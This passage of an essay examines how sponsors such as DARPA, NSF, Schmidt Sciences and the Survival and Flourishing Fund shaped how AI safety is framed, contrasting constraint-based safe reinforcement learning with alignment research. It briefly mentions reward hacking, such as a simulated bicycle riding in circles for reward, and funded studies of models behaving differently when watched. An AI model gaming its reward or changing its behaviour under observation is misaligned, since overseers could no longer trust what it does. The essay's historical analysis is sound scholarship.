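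Researchers may well find it easier to move from cars to chatbots than from one disease to another, since they don't have to build a new laboratory. But someone who has spent ten years on reachability proofs still has to give up most of the advantage of that experience to work on deception. Sponsors may therefore influence a field mainly by deciding which researchers stay in it, and only slowly by changing anyone's mind.

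The NSF evidence carries less weight because the programme, which started in 2023, recruited from a profession that earlier sponsors had already helped to build. If DARPA and the Navy had spent decades training experts in control and verification, those experts would have won many of the grants even under a new sponsor. The result shows that new sponsors don't quickly change a framing, but it doesn't show where the framing came from.

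Participants in the programme give a different reason. Alur, Durrett and colleagues (2025) write in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* that the "catalyst" for the programme was the obvious importance of safe operation in robotics and control. They consider safety just as important for chatbots and medical advice, but less well defined and more dependent on context. To address this, their February 2025 workshop brought the grant holders together with a wider group of AI safety researchers. If the meeting led to new collaborations, the money's effect on research topics would appear only after several years.

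A few control engineers have already moved beyond treating safety only as avoiding forbidden positions. *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control*, a $500,000 NSF award outside the programme, funds research on how control systems can infer and reduce the risks that people perceive. A car that is nowhere near a collision can still frighten a passenger, so a perceived risk need not be a forbidden position.

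### Benchmarks, training and real crashes

Crashes are easy to count, which might explain the framing even without sponsors' influence. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) write an example rule against collisions as one short formula meaning "never enter a collision state". They tested their shield on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, a task with little military relevance.

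Counting violations also lets researchers find unwelcome results. In most of the experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one. When OpenAI compared algorithms in Safety Gym, Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam had helped to invent, stayed within the limits less reliably than simpler methods. A field needs this kind of evidence, which is much harder to get for a vague idea such as doing what people want.

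But measurement can't be the whole explanation, since researchers can measure wrong goals too. In the 2017 paper "AI Safety Gridworlds", a DeepMind team gave the system a faulty reward in some tests and scored it on a second, hidden one. Pan and colleagues did much the same with traffic and insulin. To score the system this way, someone has to write down the true goal, which is possible in a small simulation but may be impossible in a household. Crashes are easier to count, even outside a simulation.

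Training in control engineering is another plausible cause, since engineers who learned to keep machines within bounds will naturally see learning machines the same way. Federal News Network described the NSF programme as an attempt to apply the safety principles behind bridges and airplanes to software. CPS-VO's *Provable Enforcement of Hard Constraints in Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers for Safety-Critical CPS*, a separate NSF-funded project, describes constraints in its abstract as a "common approach towards capturing safety" in reinforcement learning.

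Yet Norbert Wiener, a founder of control theory, gave one of the clearest early warnings about wrong goals. He had worked on predicting the paths of enemy aircraft during the Second World War, and in 1960 he wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. His training did not stop him from questioning the goal. Safety Gym also counts against training in control theory as the explanation, because it came from a machine learning laboratory.

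The last explanation is that robots do collide with things. This explains a great deal, including why the Dutch, the Belgians and OpenAI all simulated obstacles, and why the two NSF projects on generative AI were the ones that discussed intended behaviour.

The risk of crashes doesn't explain why researchers take a robot's goal as given. The car that stops on the ramp is a physical machine, but its problem is still the reward. The mathematics encourages researchers to separate the task from the limits, and that habit seems to explain this part of the framing better than crashes or sponsors do.

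The demand for certification comes partly from regulators, and NSF asked for rigorous evidence without any military reason. Still, DARPA and the car companies spent much more money on that demand, and specified it in much more detail, than most researchers would have on their own.

### Alignment research has sponsors too

If we suspect that military funding narrowed one field, we should ask the same questions about alignment. Its central idea, that a system can earn reward without doing what its designers intended, is again older than the funding. In 1998, long before any foundation paid for alignment research, two researchers in Copenhagen reported that a simulated bicycle had learned to ride in circles because they rewarded it for moving towards a goal without penalising it for moving away. Norbert Wiener had warned about this kind of problem decades earlier.

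Later sponsors helped turn these observations into a profession, and their preferences are easy to see. The projects listed in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include work on preventing reward hacking, improving human oversight, and testing whether models behave differently when watched. At least five project titles contain the phrase "inference-time", meaning while the model is producing an answer. So many researchers are unlikely to have chosen the same phrase by chance. One of the five projects concerns robots, so an interest in alignment doesn't exclude physical safety either.

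The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) is an even plainer example of steering. The fund devoted a whole grant round to one kind of mechanism, computer hardware that could verify whether its users were complying with agreed rules, whereas DARPA's briefing for Assured Autonomy named several technical approaches. The money came from Jaan Tallinn (an investor who has long worried about AI), the Future of Life Institute and another donor.

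AI companies also have preferences about what gets studied. A company that sells a chatbot benefits directly from research that makes the chatbot follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, but has less reason to fund a study of whether to sell it at all. Philanthropists worried about catastrophe may neglect ordinary harms, such as a benefits system that wrongly cuts off payments. These incentives don't make the research wrong, just as Air Force money doesn't make a theorem about pursuit false.

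The test gives rather similar results for the two fields when applied evenly. In each case, the main idea came before the sponsors now most closely associated with it. The sponsors enlarged the field, supplied some of its problems and rewarded people for using particular words. The evidence for that is better than the evidence that they invented either framing.

### What researchers say about taking the money

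In a 2019 opinion column for their profession's magazine, *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think*, the roboticists Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan argued that sponsors give grants partly to influence what researchers do. They wrote that corporations, DARPA and the NSF "all have agendas" and want to change research priorities, for better or worse.

Bretl and colleagues' best evidence concerns the civilian agency, the NSF. An earlier study of its National Robotics Initiative found that 22% of the pairs of co-authors the program funded had not worked together before, and that the money made researchers more likely to publish outside the usual robotics fields. It is hard to tell how large the effect was without knowing how many new partnerships form among researchers who don't get the money. Bretl and colleagues thought this influence was largely good, but they gave no example of a sponsor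 changing how someone defined safety.

The science writer John Horgan had a more direct experience in 2005, when a defense contractor paid him for ideas about fighting terrorism. He recounts in *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?* that he suggested distributing the writings of Gene Sharp, a scholar of nonviolent protest, among people whom terrorists might recruit. The contractor rejected only that proposal, as "too political". But DARPA had given Sharp a grant in 1968 for his research on nonviolence, so the military establishment's willingness to fund the subject varied over time.

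The most relevant testimony comes from Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher and Quaker who finished a doctorate in the late 1970s on how people form mental maps of their surroundings. He has written that the only agency interested in funding this work wanted cruise missiles that could find their way to a target. He refused, moved to medical AI, and later returned to robots without taking military money.

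Kuipers kept his principles and had a successful career, but the sponsor still affected what he studied for some years. This kind of influence doesn't appear in funding acknowledgements, because a researcher who turns down a grant has nothing to acknowledge. If others with similar doubts also left robot navigation, a larger share of the remaining researchers would have been comfortable with its military uses, even if no official had changed anyone's mind.
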